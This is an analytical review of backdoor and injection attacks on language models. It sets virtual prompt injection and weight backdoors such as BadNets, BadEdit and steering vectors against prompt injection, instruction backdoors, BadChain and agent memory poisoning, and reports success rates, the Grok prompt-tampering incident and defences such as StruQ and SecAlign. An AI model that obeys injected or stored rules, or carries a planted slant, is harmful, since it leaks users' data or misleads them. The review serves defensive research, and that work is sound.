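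Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size across a wider range of models. They had Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might, then trained models on the questions and answers without mentioning the persona. This is very close to a virtual prompt, although the researchers present it as a model of careless data selection with no attacker. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were these questions and answers and the rest were passages from books.

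Across 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned more of the slant. The trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data ($p = 0.022$) but not after one ($p = 0.40$). In Gemma 2, however, the larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, rather than its larger ones unusually robust. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored nearly the maximum for bias.

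These results show that strong models can absorb a slant from a few dozen examples. They are weaker evidence that virtual prompts work as conditional instructions, because Bowen and colleagues measured bias only on questions about Biden, and the book passages did not teach the models to treat anyone else fairly.

Earlier results with fixed phrases are similarly mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge the sentiment of a text. A 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. In another experiment from the paper, as summarised by Bowen and colleagues, the poisoning was meant to make the model's outputs useless, and the largest model was the least affected.

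### A replication with no negative answers

Some results reported under the name VPI don't involve a virtual prompt tied to a topic. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates for "VPI" sentiment steering that range from 13.8% on Llama 2 7B to 81.7% on Llama 2 13B, but its trigger is a fixed phrase, "Discussing OpenAI", placed in front of unrelated instructions. These figures therefore can't confirm or contradict the 2023 results. Das and colleagues do use topics, in a comparison with other training methods, but their attacker controls the whole training run.

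Li and colleagues, a different group, ran the closest replication in their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. They kept Alpaca's 52,000 examples and the 1% poisoning rate, and again trained all weights. They replaced the old model with three newer base models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and used GPT-5.1 both to write the poisoned data and to judge sentiment.

The code attack worked better than in 2023. The planted line appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of Python answers and at most 1.5% of other answers. The test used 200 instructions instead of the 164 half-written functions that Yan and colleagues used. The higher rate fits the suspicion that the mismatch between training and testing held the 2023 rate down, though the new models and the new teacher could also explain it.

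The attempt to make the three models negative about Biden failed. None gave a negative answer, and between 69.5% and 71.5% of their answers were positive. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack changed the models' attitude, but in the wrong direction.

The evidence for a positive shift is weak because Li and colleagues report no results for clean models. Clean Alpaca was already positive in 82.5% of its answers about Biden, so 70% could be a normal rate, or even a slightly reduced one. Li and colleagues do report that only 0.0% to 0.5% of answers on other topics were positive. But if GPT-5.1 was judging sentiment towards Biden in those answers too, it would have found none, and the low figure would not show how a clean model answers questions about him.

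That leaves the absence of negative answers to explain. Li and colleagues offer two possible reasons: GPT-5.1 may have written less negative training answers than text-davinci-003 did, or it may apply a different standard as a judge. (They name GPT-4 as the original judge of sentiment, but Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT for that and GPT-4 only for quality.)

A stricter judge seems unlikely to fully explain the result. It might rate a mildly critical answer as neutral, but if the attack had worked as it did in 2023, some of the three models' roughly 600 answers should have been critical enough for any judge. The models' size is also an unlikely cause. The same three models learned the planted line of code, which was the harder behaviour in the original experiments, and Bowen and colleagues found a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model especially easy to poison.

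The training answers are the more likely cause. An instruction to be subtly more negative where appropriate leaves the teacher model free to give balanced answers, and a recent model may do so. A student trained to imitate those answers would be balanced too. Bowen and colleagues used GPT-4 to confirm that their training answers were strongly negative, but Li and colleagues report no such check. A mistake in preparing the data could also have produced the same result. Rating the planted answers and testing a clean copy of each model would largely settle the question.

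## How it differs from attacks that place text in the context

Attackers can also steer a model by writing instructions into its input, without changing its training data or weights. Unlike a virtual prompt, this text has to be in the context when the model answers, so someone who can read the whole context can find and remove it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is any attack that puts an instruction into the model's input. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types an instruction the operator doesn't want the model to follow, such as a request to ignore its earlier instructions. The attack takes effect immediately, usually affects only that conversation, and appears in full in the log. It harms the operator or whoever the attacker uses the output against.

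In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document and waits for someone else's model to read it. The victim is an innocent user, as in virtual prompt injection (VPI). But Yan and colleagues point out that the hidden instruction has to reach the input every time, whereas a virtual prompt needs nothing more from the attacker after training. However, a virtual prompt is less flexible, because the attacker can't change the planted behaviour once training is over, while the owner of a web page can rewrite its hidden instruction every day.

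Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, which introduces a platform for testing these attacks, write the model's response as

$$R = g(I_t \oplus C')$$

Here $g$ is the model, $I_t$ is the user's instruction, and $C'$ is a document or web page where the attacker has inserted text. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the inserted task in its response $R$.

Tests reported in April 2026 covered ten models, which answered questions about short passages. The inserted tasks were to pass on a phishing link, promote a product, claim that the user's subscription or quota had run out, or imitate a system failure. Even without disguise, the inserted text succeeded at least 70% of the time with eight of the ten models. The rate was 70% with GPT-5, 83% with Gemini 3 Pro and 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors that may resist these attacks better.

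Geng and colleagues also tested eight defences on a small Qwen model, averaging over 13 datasets. Without a defence, the undisguised attack succeeded 56% of the time. PISanitizer, which cleans the context before the model reads it, reduced this to 11%, but an attack that adapted to the defence still succeeded 86% of the time. SecAlign++, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, limited the adaptive attack's success rate to 21% but lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 58%.

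The defences did worst when the inserted text contained no instruction, only a false statement that answered the user's question. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and at least 44% with seven of the eight defences. The eighth blocked nearly everything, including harmless text. Searching the context for suspicious instructions doesn't reveal this kind of attack or a virtual prompt. But unlike a virtual prompt, the false statement is in the context, where a reader can check it against another source.

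### Instructions that an assistant's maker hides

Some companies let customers build an assistant by writing instructions for an existing model, without training it. Customers had created more than three million of OpenAI's version, called GPTs, by early 2024. People who use an assistant normally can't read its instructions. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens if the maker adds a conditional rule to them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the rule works until someone edits the instructions.

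One version of the attack is triggered by a topic, which makes it the closest in-context counterpart to VPI. The assistant had to label news items as positive or negative, and the hidden rule was to give every item on a chosen topic the same label. When the rule was to label world news negative, GPT-4 did so for 97% of world news items, where guessing would give 50%. On other topics its labels were 95.7% accurate, compared with 98.3% under harmless instructions. The other five models applied the rule to 60–82% of world news items.

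The model has to recognise the topic before it can apply the rule. When the trigger was a non-spam text message, GPT-4 gave the planted negative label only 58.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in telling spam from other messages. These rates can't be compared with the 44.5% of negative answers about Joe Biden, because choosing one of two labels is much simpler than slanting an essay.

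The platform stores the instructions, so it can inspect them even if users can't. Zhang and colleagues inserted a rule with a fixed trigger word into 198 real sets of instructions and had GPT-4 examine them sentence by sentence. It found every planted rule but also flagged 7.7% of the clean instructions. GPT-3.5 also found them all, with 5.8% false alarms. At that rate, 174,000 out of three million assistants would be wrongly flagged. Newer models seem to be better at this. In a small test in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 recognised every version of the 2024 attack, including the one with a topic trigger, and raised no false alarms, though more recent instruction backdoors are harder to spot.

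### The Grok incident of May 2025

The public has already used a major chatbot that had a hidden instruction on a political topic. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about other things. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

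xAI's statement, which Platformer quotes, says that someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, and xAI reversed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok had an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025).

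The instruction had much the same purpose as a virtual prompt, but it was text, so xAI could say when it had appeared and remove it without retraining the model. Platformer reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. If the same instruction had been in the weights, the company would have had to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, and could not have identified a particular sentence as the cause.

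The instruction was also easy to notice because it affected answers on unrelated subjects. In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, the planted slant hardly spread even to neighbouring topics. If Grok's answers had changed only when users asked about South Africa, people might have taken much longer to notice the problem.

*Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the subject. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is generally poor evidence, but this one matched what the company later said.

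xAI then published its prompts on GitHub, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists xAI and Anthropic as companies that publish system prompts, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that don't do so for their leading models.

A published prompt isn't necessarily the one in use. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published versions. A complete, automatic record would fix this.

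### Poisoned examples of reasoning

An attacker can also teach a model a rule through examples in the prompt, without stating it. People often include a few worked problems to show the model how to reason. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which some of the worked problems contain a trigger phrase and an extra step at the end, such as multiplying the answer by 2.1. When a new question contains the phrase, the model tends to add the same step.

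BadChain, which places examples in the prompt, is similar to planting a virtual prompt because in both cases the model works out a rule from examples that never state it. But the BadChain examples have to be in the input every time, so a log of the full prompt contains them. The attacker must also control the user's prompt while the model is in use. Xiang and colleagues suggest this could happen if the user buys prompts from a dishonest supplier or if someone intercepts and alters the user's messages.

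A few examples teach a model a rule poorly unless they include the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that two poisoned examples did no better than guessing on a simple sentiment task, where a written rule succeeded 90% to 100% of the time. Xiang and colleagues' attack, which adds a reasoning step to the examples, succeeded on average 77% of the time with Llama 2 and 97% with GPT-4 across six harder reasoning tasks. Versions without that step never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time.

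Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. In their BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues tested this on models of different sizes. Their results for school maths problems, in percent, are:

| Model | Problems solved without the attack | Answers with the planted step | Answers with the exact planted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 82.5 | 8.6 |
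| Llama 2 13B | 34.0 | 81.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.0 | 94.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9 | 96.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 99.2 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The last column supports this, but the difference may simply reflect how well the models solve the problems. The planted result is the correct answer multiplied by 2.1, so a model has to solve the problem before it can produce that result, and the small models usually couldn't. In the second-to-last column, even the smallest model added the planted step more than 80% of the time. An attacker who only wanted wrong answers would do nearly as well against a small model.

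The trend doesn't hold on every task either. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the planted answer 60.9% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version gave it 9.3% of the time.

### Rules in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a persistent memory of notes that they save in one session and load in later ones. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) shows that an attacker can get a conditional rule into these notes. This attack falls between prompt injection and a virtual prompt, because the rule remains after the attacker's text is gone but is stored outside the weights.

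The attack begins when a user asks the agent a question about a document that contains a hidden instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain account whenever it creates a calendar event. Later, in a new session, the user asks for an ordinary calendar event. The agent loads its memory, finds the rule and invites the attacker's account, which reveals the details of the meeting. The attacker only has to publish the document and never interacts with the agent.

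Huang and colleagues tested two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, each with three Chinese models in place of its usual one. They tried rules for email, calendars, shared documents and forms, and averaged over these tasks:

| Agent | Model | Rule stored (%) | Acted on in the same session (%) | Acted on in a later session (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7 | 37.5 | 92.5 |
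| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4 | 52.2 | 82.5 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3-Max | 61.7 | 6.4 | 70.0 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6 | 65.8 | 75.8 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5 | 73.9 | 60.0 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3-Max | 68.1 | 43.3 | 30.8 |

For Claude Code, the rates in the last column are higher than the rates at which the agent stored the rule, so the later sessions must have started with the rule already in memory. If the two stages are independent, multiplying their rates gives an estimated success rate for the whole attack of roughly 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw.

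Claude Code with Qwen3-Max is the most worrying case. It leaked information in only 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the document but in 70% of later sessions, so a tester who watched only the first session would conclude that the agent had mostly resisted the attack.

Like a virtual prompt, the rule has an if-then form, and an innocent request triggers it. But the rule is stored as a sentence that takes effect only after it is loaded back into the context, so the user can open the memory, read it and delete it. The rule can also weaken over time. After five harmless tasks, the success rate was lower than at the start for all four kinds of rule on both agents. It fell from 86.7% to 50.0% for forms on Claude Code and from 36.7% to 10.0% for email on OpenClaw, although the calendar rule hardly weakened. Huang and colleagues see no consistent decline, since some rates rose along the way,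 and each figure appears to come from only about 30 trials. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so a virtual prompt shouldn't weaken in this way.

Huang and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to ask the user before saving rules from outside sources or acting on stored rules that might reveal information. With PDF files, the reminder reduced the rate at which Claude Code stored the calendar rule from 83.3% to 6.7%. With plain text, the rate only fell from 96.7% to 84.4%. Once the rule was in memory, Claude Code acted on it 96.7% of the time with or without the reminder. A likely reason is that the agent mistakes a stored rule for the user's own preference, since nothing in the note shows that it came from a stranger's document.

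### The attacks side by side

Xu and Parhi list instruction backdoors, BadChain and VPI as attacks on the training phase, although instruction backdoors and BadChain involve no training. For a defender, it is more useful to group attacks by where the instruction is when the model answers. The last column of the table applies when there is a log of everything in the context.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | When it acts | How long it lasts | Who is harmed | What the log shows |
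|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Their own message | At once | Usually one conversation | The operator or third parties | The instruction, in the user's message |
| Indirect prompt injection | A page or document that the model reads | When the model reads it | As long as the text stays there | Users whose model reads it | The instruction, in the fetched text |
| Instruction backdoor | The assistant's instructions | When an input fits the rule | Until someone edits the instructions | The assistant's users | The rule, in the system message |
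| BadChain | The user's prompt | When the question contains the trigger | As long as the attacker controls the prompt | Users of that prompt | The altered examples and the trigger |
| Memory poisoning | A document that the user gives the agent | In later sessions, on a matching task | Until someone deletes the note, or it loses its effect | The agent's user | The rule, in the loaded memory |
| Virtual prompt | A small part of the training data | When a question fits the trigger scenario | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who asks about the topic | Only the question and the answer |

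In a log that contains only the user's messages and the model's answers, an indirect injection or a poisoned memory looks exactly like a virtual prompt. To tell them apart, an operator also has to keep the fetched pages, the system message and the memory.

### Why defences have nothing to separate

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so it can easily mistake a sentence in a web page for a request from the user. Several defences try to make the difference clear. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, describe two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, which divide the input into a section for instructions and a section for data. In the training examples, the first section contains a genuine instruction $s_1$. The second contains ordinary text $d$ with another instruction, $s_2$, inside it. StruQ trains the model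 to give the answer $y_w$, which responds to $s_1$ and ignores $s_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\sum \ln P_\theta(y_w \mid s_1,\; d \oplus s_2)$$

SecAlign also shows the model the answer to $s_2$ as an example to avoid. On a phishing test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, an attack that combined several known techniques succeeded every time without a defence, 39.4% of the time with StruQ, and never with SecAlign.

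These defences are meant to make the model distrust an instruction based on its position in the input. A question about Joe Biden is a genuine instruction from the user and belongs in the trusted section. The data section may be empty, and the input contains no $s_2$. A model with a virtual prompt can therefore follow the separation perfectly and still give a slanted answer, because it has learned to answer the trusted question that way.

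Filters that clean the input have the same problem. Let $D$ be a perfect filter that removes every untrusted instruction $s$, and let $\theta$ be the clean model's weights and $\theta'$ the poisoned model's. Then

$$M_\theta\big(D(x \oplus s)\big) = M_\theta(x), \qquad M_{\theta'}\big(D(x)\big) = M_{\theta'}(x)$$

A filter that removes injected text from the input restores a clean model's normal answer. When the model has instead been fine-tuned to act as if that text were present, the filter receives only the user's question and passes it on unchanged, so the poisoned weights still produce the steered answer. An operator could add a counter-instruction, such as a request for balance, which might counteract the planted behaviour but would not remove its source.

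Training with StruQ or SecAlign is also unlikely to remove the slant, because the examples teach a model which of two written instructions to follow rather than what tone to use in an answer. Chen, Li and colleagues found that neither defence stops an attack that combines a planted backdoor with prompt injection.

An operator who suspects a virtual prompt can check whether the context is the cause by asking the question again with no system message, memory or fetched text. If the answer is still slanted, the slant comes from the weights, though the clean model may have it too. People who use a chatbot through a company's website or app usually can't run this test, because the company adds text that they can't see or remove. In May 2025, Grok's users couldn't have told from its answers alone whether its behavior came from the prompt or the weights.

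## How it differs from other backdoors stored in the weights

A slanted answer that comes from the weights can have a cause other than a virtual prompt. Researchers have planted many other backdoors in language models, and most differ from a virtual prompt in what triggers the behaviour, what the model then writes, or both.

The trigger can be a fixed phrase or the meaning of the input. The output can be fixed, such as a single label or sentence, or the model can carry out an instruction for each input. The classic backdoor links a rare word to one label, so the model only has to connect one string with another. A virtual prompt about Joe Biden is more demanding, because the model has to recognise the subject in questions it has never seen and work out a slightly critical answer to each one.

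### How each kind works

BadNets-style poisoning, named after the 2017 attack on image classifiers, adds a trigger to some training examples and changes their answers to one that the attacker has chosen. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, tried this on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to label film reviews as positive or negative. They put the rare word "tq" into copies of the reviews, labelled all the copies negative, and trained the model on copies and originals together. With 67,349 reviews the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, and with only 15 it still succeeded 73.7% of the time. If $\tau$ is the trigger and $y^*$ the chosen answer, the two goals compare as follows:

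$$\text{BadNets: } M(x \oplus \tau) = y^* \qquad\qquad \text{virtual prompt: } M(x) = \text{response to } x \oplus p, \;\; x \in X_t$$

A virtual prompt works on the input as the user wrote it, and the output depends on $x$, whereas BadNets requires someone to add $\tau$ to the input and gives the same output whatever $x$ is about.

Composite triggers require several words at once. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one ordinary word in the instruction and another in the text it refers to, so that users would rarely set off the backdoor by accident. They also trained the model to answer normally when only some of the words were present. These examples serve the same purpose as the near misses in the Harry Potter experiment. If each of $n$ words has its own place in the prompt, there are $2^n - 2$ incomplete combinations to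 cover. On Emotion, a dataset of emotional messages, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the planted label every time both words were present, and about 2% of the time when the trigger was incomplete. But this precision may be hard to reproduce. In *ELBA-Bench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran the composite attack on Llama 2 7B, and false triggers set off the backdoor 34% of the time on Emotion and 99% of the time on a dataset of tweets.

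Direct weight editing doesn't use ordinary training at all. BadEdit, the method that Li and colleagues propose, treats one part of a model's layer as a memory that stores values under keys. A key $k$ is the internal activity that a piece of text produces, and the layer's weight matrix $W$ turns it into a value $v = Wk$, which influences the next word. The attacker works out which keys the trigger produces in about 15 sentences and which values would lead to the planted answer. The method then looks for a change $\Delta$ to the weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

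$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K - V \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_b - V_b \rVert^2$$

The first term preserves the existing memories, $K$ and $V$, and the second adds the new ones, $K_b$ and $V_b$. The edit takes about two minutes.

A simple case suggests why this method suits rare words. Suppose the trigger has a single key of length 1, and let $c$ measure how strongly ordinary text already uses the same direction. The best edit moves the layer's output $1/(1+c)$ of the distance to the planted value. For a word that rarely occurs, $c$ might be 0.1, and the edit covers 91% of the distance. If $c$ is 9, the edit covers only 10%, because a larger change would damage too many existing memories. A topic such as Biden involves many keys that ordinary text uses constantly. A value that means "be subtly more negative" would also be hard to find, since the words that make an answer critical vary from question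 to question.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone, so it belongs to this family only loosely. *BackdoorLLM*, the benchmark by Li and colleagues (a different group), includes one such method, the Trojan Activation Attack. The attacker compares the model's internal activity on a normal answer with its activity on an unwanted answer from a model without safety training, and keeps the difference as a vector $v$. Whenever the model runs, software adds this vector to the activity $h$ at one layer:

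$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector pushes the model in a general direction, such as towards toxicity, with a strength set by $\alpha$. The model still generates each answer anew, and the vector takes effect without needing a trigger in the input.

Steering had mixed effects on whether more capable models complied with harmful requests. On open-ended requests, it lowered the compliance of Llama 2 13B slightly, from 28.3% to 25.4%. When the model had to choose between a harmful and a harmless answer, steering raised its rate of harmful choices from 25.2% to 98.5%, while the smaller Llama 2 7B reached only 67.5%. The benchmark's conclusion that steering fails on more capable models is based on comparing the larger model's open-ended result with the smaller models' multiple-choice results. It is better supported that no single steering strength $\alpha$ worked for every model and task, so the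 attacker has to search for a new value for each.

Yan and colleagues treat any planted behaviour as the result of an injected virtual prompt. The teacher model follows that prompt separately for each question, so the steered answers share a tone but no fixed text. However, the questions tend to share a string, such as Joe Biden's name in nearly every question about him, so a model could partly be reacting to that string. A *ToxScreen* model criticised Elon Musk when asked about gigafactories, which is better evidence that a model can respond to the subject itself.

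The table places some typical examples.

| Trigger | Fixed output | New output for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | The usual forms of BadNets, composite triggers and BadEdit | A phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests |
| Meaning of the input | A virtual prompt that adds the "pwned!" line to Python code | A virtual prompt that slants answers about Joe Biden |

How a backdoor is planted doesn't determine its category. The same kind of poisoning can teach a model to output one label or to comply with any harmful request, and virtual prompts fall into both categories.

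*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models that misbehave once the input reaches a certain length, whatever its wording or meaning. In one variant, the input also has to begin with a particular token. The training data for this variant includes inputs that meet both conditions, either one alone, or neither, and only those that meet both get the planted answer. Models tended to rely on the token rather than the length, which is the weaker signal.

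### Weight editing on newer models

BadEdit's best results come from older models. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on several models, which had to classify film reviews using two labels and news items using four. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the planted label without and with the trigger, when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Film reviews | News items |
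|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 49.2 → 98.2 | 35.3 → 99.1 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 58.9 → 99.5 | 27.5 → 98.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.0 → 88.6 | 34.1 → 85.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.1 → 60.7 | 31.7 → 57.0 |

About half of the reviews get the planted label even without the trigger, so 60.7% for Llama 3 is a weak result. Among reviews that would otherwise get the other label, the trigger changed the label of roughly 99% in GPT-2, 77% in Llama 2 and 24% in Llama 3.

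(The benchmark also reports that editing had no success at sentiment steering on Llama 2 7B. However, its appendix describes the third editing task as fact-checking, with "Hungarian" as the planted answer, so it's unclear what those figures measure.)

Li and colleagues, a third group, found even weaker effects on three newer base models in their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly and that did not belong to the planted category. On film reviews, the trigger changed 20.7% of these answers in Llama 3.2 1B, 1.7% in Llama 3.2 3B and 10.9% in Qwen3 4B. On news items, it changed 40.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and none in the other two models. The 40.0% is probably based on very few items, because the model had classified only about a third of the news items correctly.

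Neither study explains the decline convincingly. *BackdoorLLM* attributes it to size, arguing that larger models have more redundant parameters and so no single place to store the link. But Llama 3.2 1B is smaller than GPT-2 XL and was far more resistant. The survey suggests that modern models are deeper, so later layers dilute an edit to two early ones, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16. Perhaps the method, which its inventors developed largely on GPT-2, needs more adjustment for each new model than it received in these tests. If so, the low figures are a poor measure of the models' resistance.

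In the survey's tests, Llama 3.2 3B labelled 49.9% of the film reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing, so it's hard to say what a trigger could have disrupted. Still, the same three models readily learned to insert the "pwned!" line when the researchers poisoned their training data, so newer models don't resist every kind of backdoor.

### Topics against fixed phrases

Das and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger on the same task, which was to make a model negative or positive about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama 2 7B, using the training and test questions from the original VPI study. GPT-5 nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10.

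Two of the attacks, the composite attack and EmbedX, used fixed phrases. EmbedX optimises a trigger among the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and then shifts the embeddings of real words towards it. In both attacks, the question was about the chosen topic and also contained the trigger words. The other three attacks used the topic alone: VPI, ordinary fine-tuning on steered answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

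The clean model's mean negativity was 0.13. VPI raised it to 0.37, and the fixed-phrase attacks raised it to 0.21 and 0.22. A variant of VPI trained on answers that joined a normal response to a steered one reached 0.48. VPI left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, at 0.46, the same as the clean model's, while the mean score for negative DPO without joined answers fell to 0.36.

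Das and colleagues conclude from these results that topic triggers are generally better at making a model negative. They suggest that a fixed phrase mostly affects the weights tied to its own tokens, while a topic changes more of the model, though they didn't measure this. They also point out that the comparison is confounded because GPT-4 wrote the training answers for VPI, while Llama 2 7B itself wrote those for the other attacks.

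Ordinary fine-tuning provides a partial control, since it has the same topics as VPI but not the GPT-4 answers. Its mean was 0.21, no better than the fixed-phrase attacks, so a topic trigger alone doesn't account for VPI's lead. The averages over the three topics, without joined answers, look like this at each poisoning rate:

| Attack | Trigger | Source of the answers | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
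| VPI | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | Llama 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Topic | Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Composite trigger | Fixed phrase | Llama 2 7B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Fixed phrase | Llama 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

VPI had its full effect at a poisoning rate of 5% and did not grow stronger as the rate rose, although Das and colleagues write that every attack except EmbedX generally did. This is expected from the original study, where the slant levelled off at or below 1%.

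Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect until the training data contained only steered answers, at which point it slightly outperformed VPI. Llama's own answers were therefore negative enough to teach the slant, so their quality can't fully explain the weak results when fewer of the answers were steered. The training settings may also matter, because Das and colleagues ran each published attack with its original code and settings.

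The results at 100% are also hard to interpret as backdoors, because the data contains no ordinary examples to teach the model to treat other subjects normally. Das and colleagues measured negativity only on the three chosen topics, so a model that had become negative about everything would have scored just as well.

Results were similar on a larger model, Llama 2 13B, though the comparison covered only the composite attack and ordinary fine-tuning, with mean negativity of 0.22 and 0.21 respectively. Finding out whether topics make better triggers than phrases would require training all the attacks on answers from the same teacher, with comparable settings, and also testing them on neighbouring topics.

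### Why positive steering barely registered

None of the attacks made the model much more positive. Mean negativity was 0.13 for the clean model, 0.11 with VPI, and 0.11 to 0.12 with the fixed-phrase attacks. With DPO it rose to 0.15, the opposite of the intended effect.

Das and colleagues agree with the original VPI study that a model which is already positive has little room to become more so. They add that positive answers may be harder to learn, and to test this they measured how likely the clean model found the training answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a high value means that the model finds a text surprising. The likelihood margin compares a negative answer $y^-$ with a positive answer $y^+$ to the same question:

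$$M = \ln P_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \ln P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

A positive margin means that the model finds the negative answer more likely.

| Topic | Perplexity, positive answers | Perplexity, negative answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

The negative answers were more likely on every topic. For Biden, the difference in perplexity is about 0.3 nats per token. Das and colleagues argue that a small amount of training can't easily overcome such a preference, so negative steering has a larger effect under the same settings.

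The measurement is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow directly from it. Each model was trained on either positive or negative answers, never both, so the two kinds didn't compete during training. A less likely answer also has a higher loss, which gives training more to correct. And the explanation covers only the difference between positive and negative steering, not why VPI did better than the fixed-phrase attacks.

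A simpler explanation is the rating scale. The judge's instructions defined 0 as no negativity and 10 as extreme negativity, so a neutral answer and a very positive one could both score 0. The clean model already scored 0.13, so even a very effective positive slant could lower the score only slightly. Yan and colleagues used separate labels for neutral and positive answers, and they found a large positive shift on abortion. A scale from very negative to very positive would show whether Llama 2 really resisted.

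### Two attacks called VPI

Much of the later literature uses "VPI" to mean something other than a virtual prompt. *BackdoorLLM*'s overview of attacks lists VPI as having a "topic trigger", but Li and colleagues put the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI" before every poisoned instruction. In one example, the phrase precedes a request to name a famous computer scientist, and the model refuses to answer. In another, it precedes a request to add commas to a sentence, and the model replies "You are stupid!"

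The mix-up is understandable because Yan and colleagues describe one of their trigger scenarios as "discussing OpenAI", and the benchmark uses that description as the trigger itself. The benchmark also changes the output. Its sentiment-steering examples show a fixed insult instead of a more negative view of OpenAI. This version of VPI therefore differs from a virtual prompt in having both a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed output.

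The benchmark's results for Llama 2 7B show that the name matters little. This table gives success rates in percent with the trigger present, and all the triggers are fixed phrases.

| Trigger | Sentiment steering (insult) | Refusal | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 26.3 |
| One made-up word ("BadNets") | 65.0 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
| "Discussing OpenAI" ("VPI") | 13.8 | 99.0 | 81.8 |
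| A statement of the current year ("Sleeper") | 5.1 | 54.9 | 82.8 |
| All three phrases together | 63.3 | 82.2 | 84.8 |

The 98.99% refusal score shows that a model can learn to give a stock refusal whenever an instruction opens with two particular words, but not that it would learn to refuse questions about a subject, which would require it to recognise the subject without those words.

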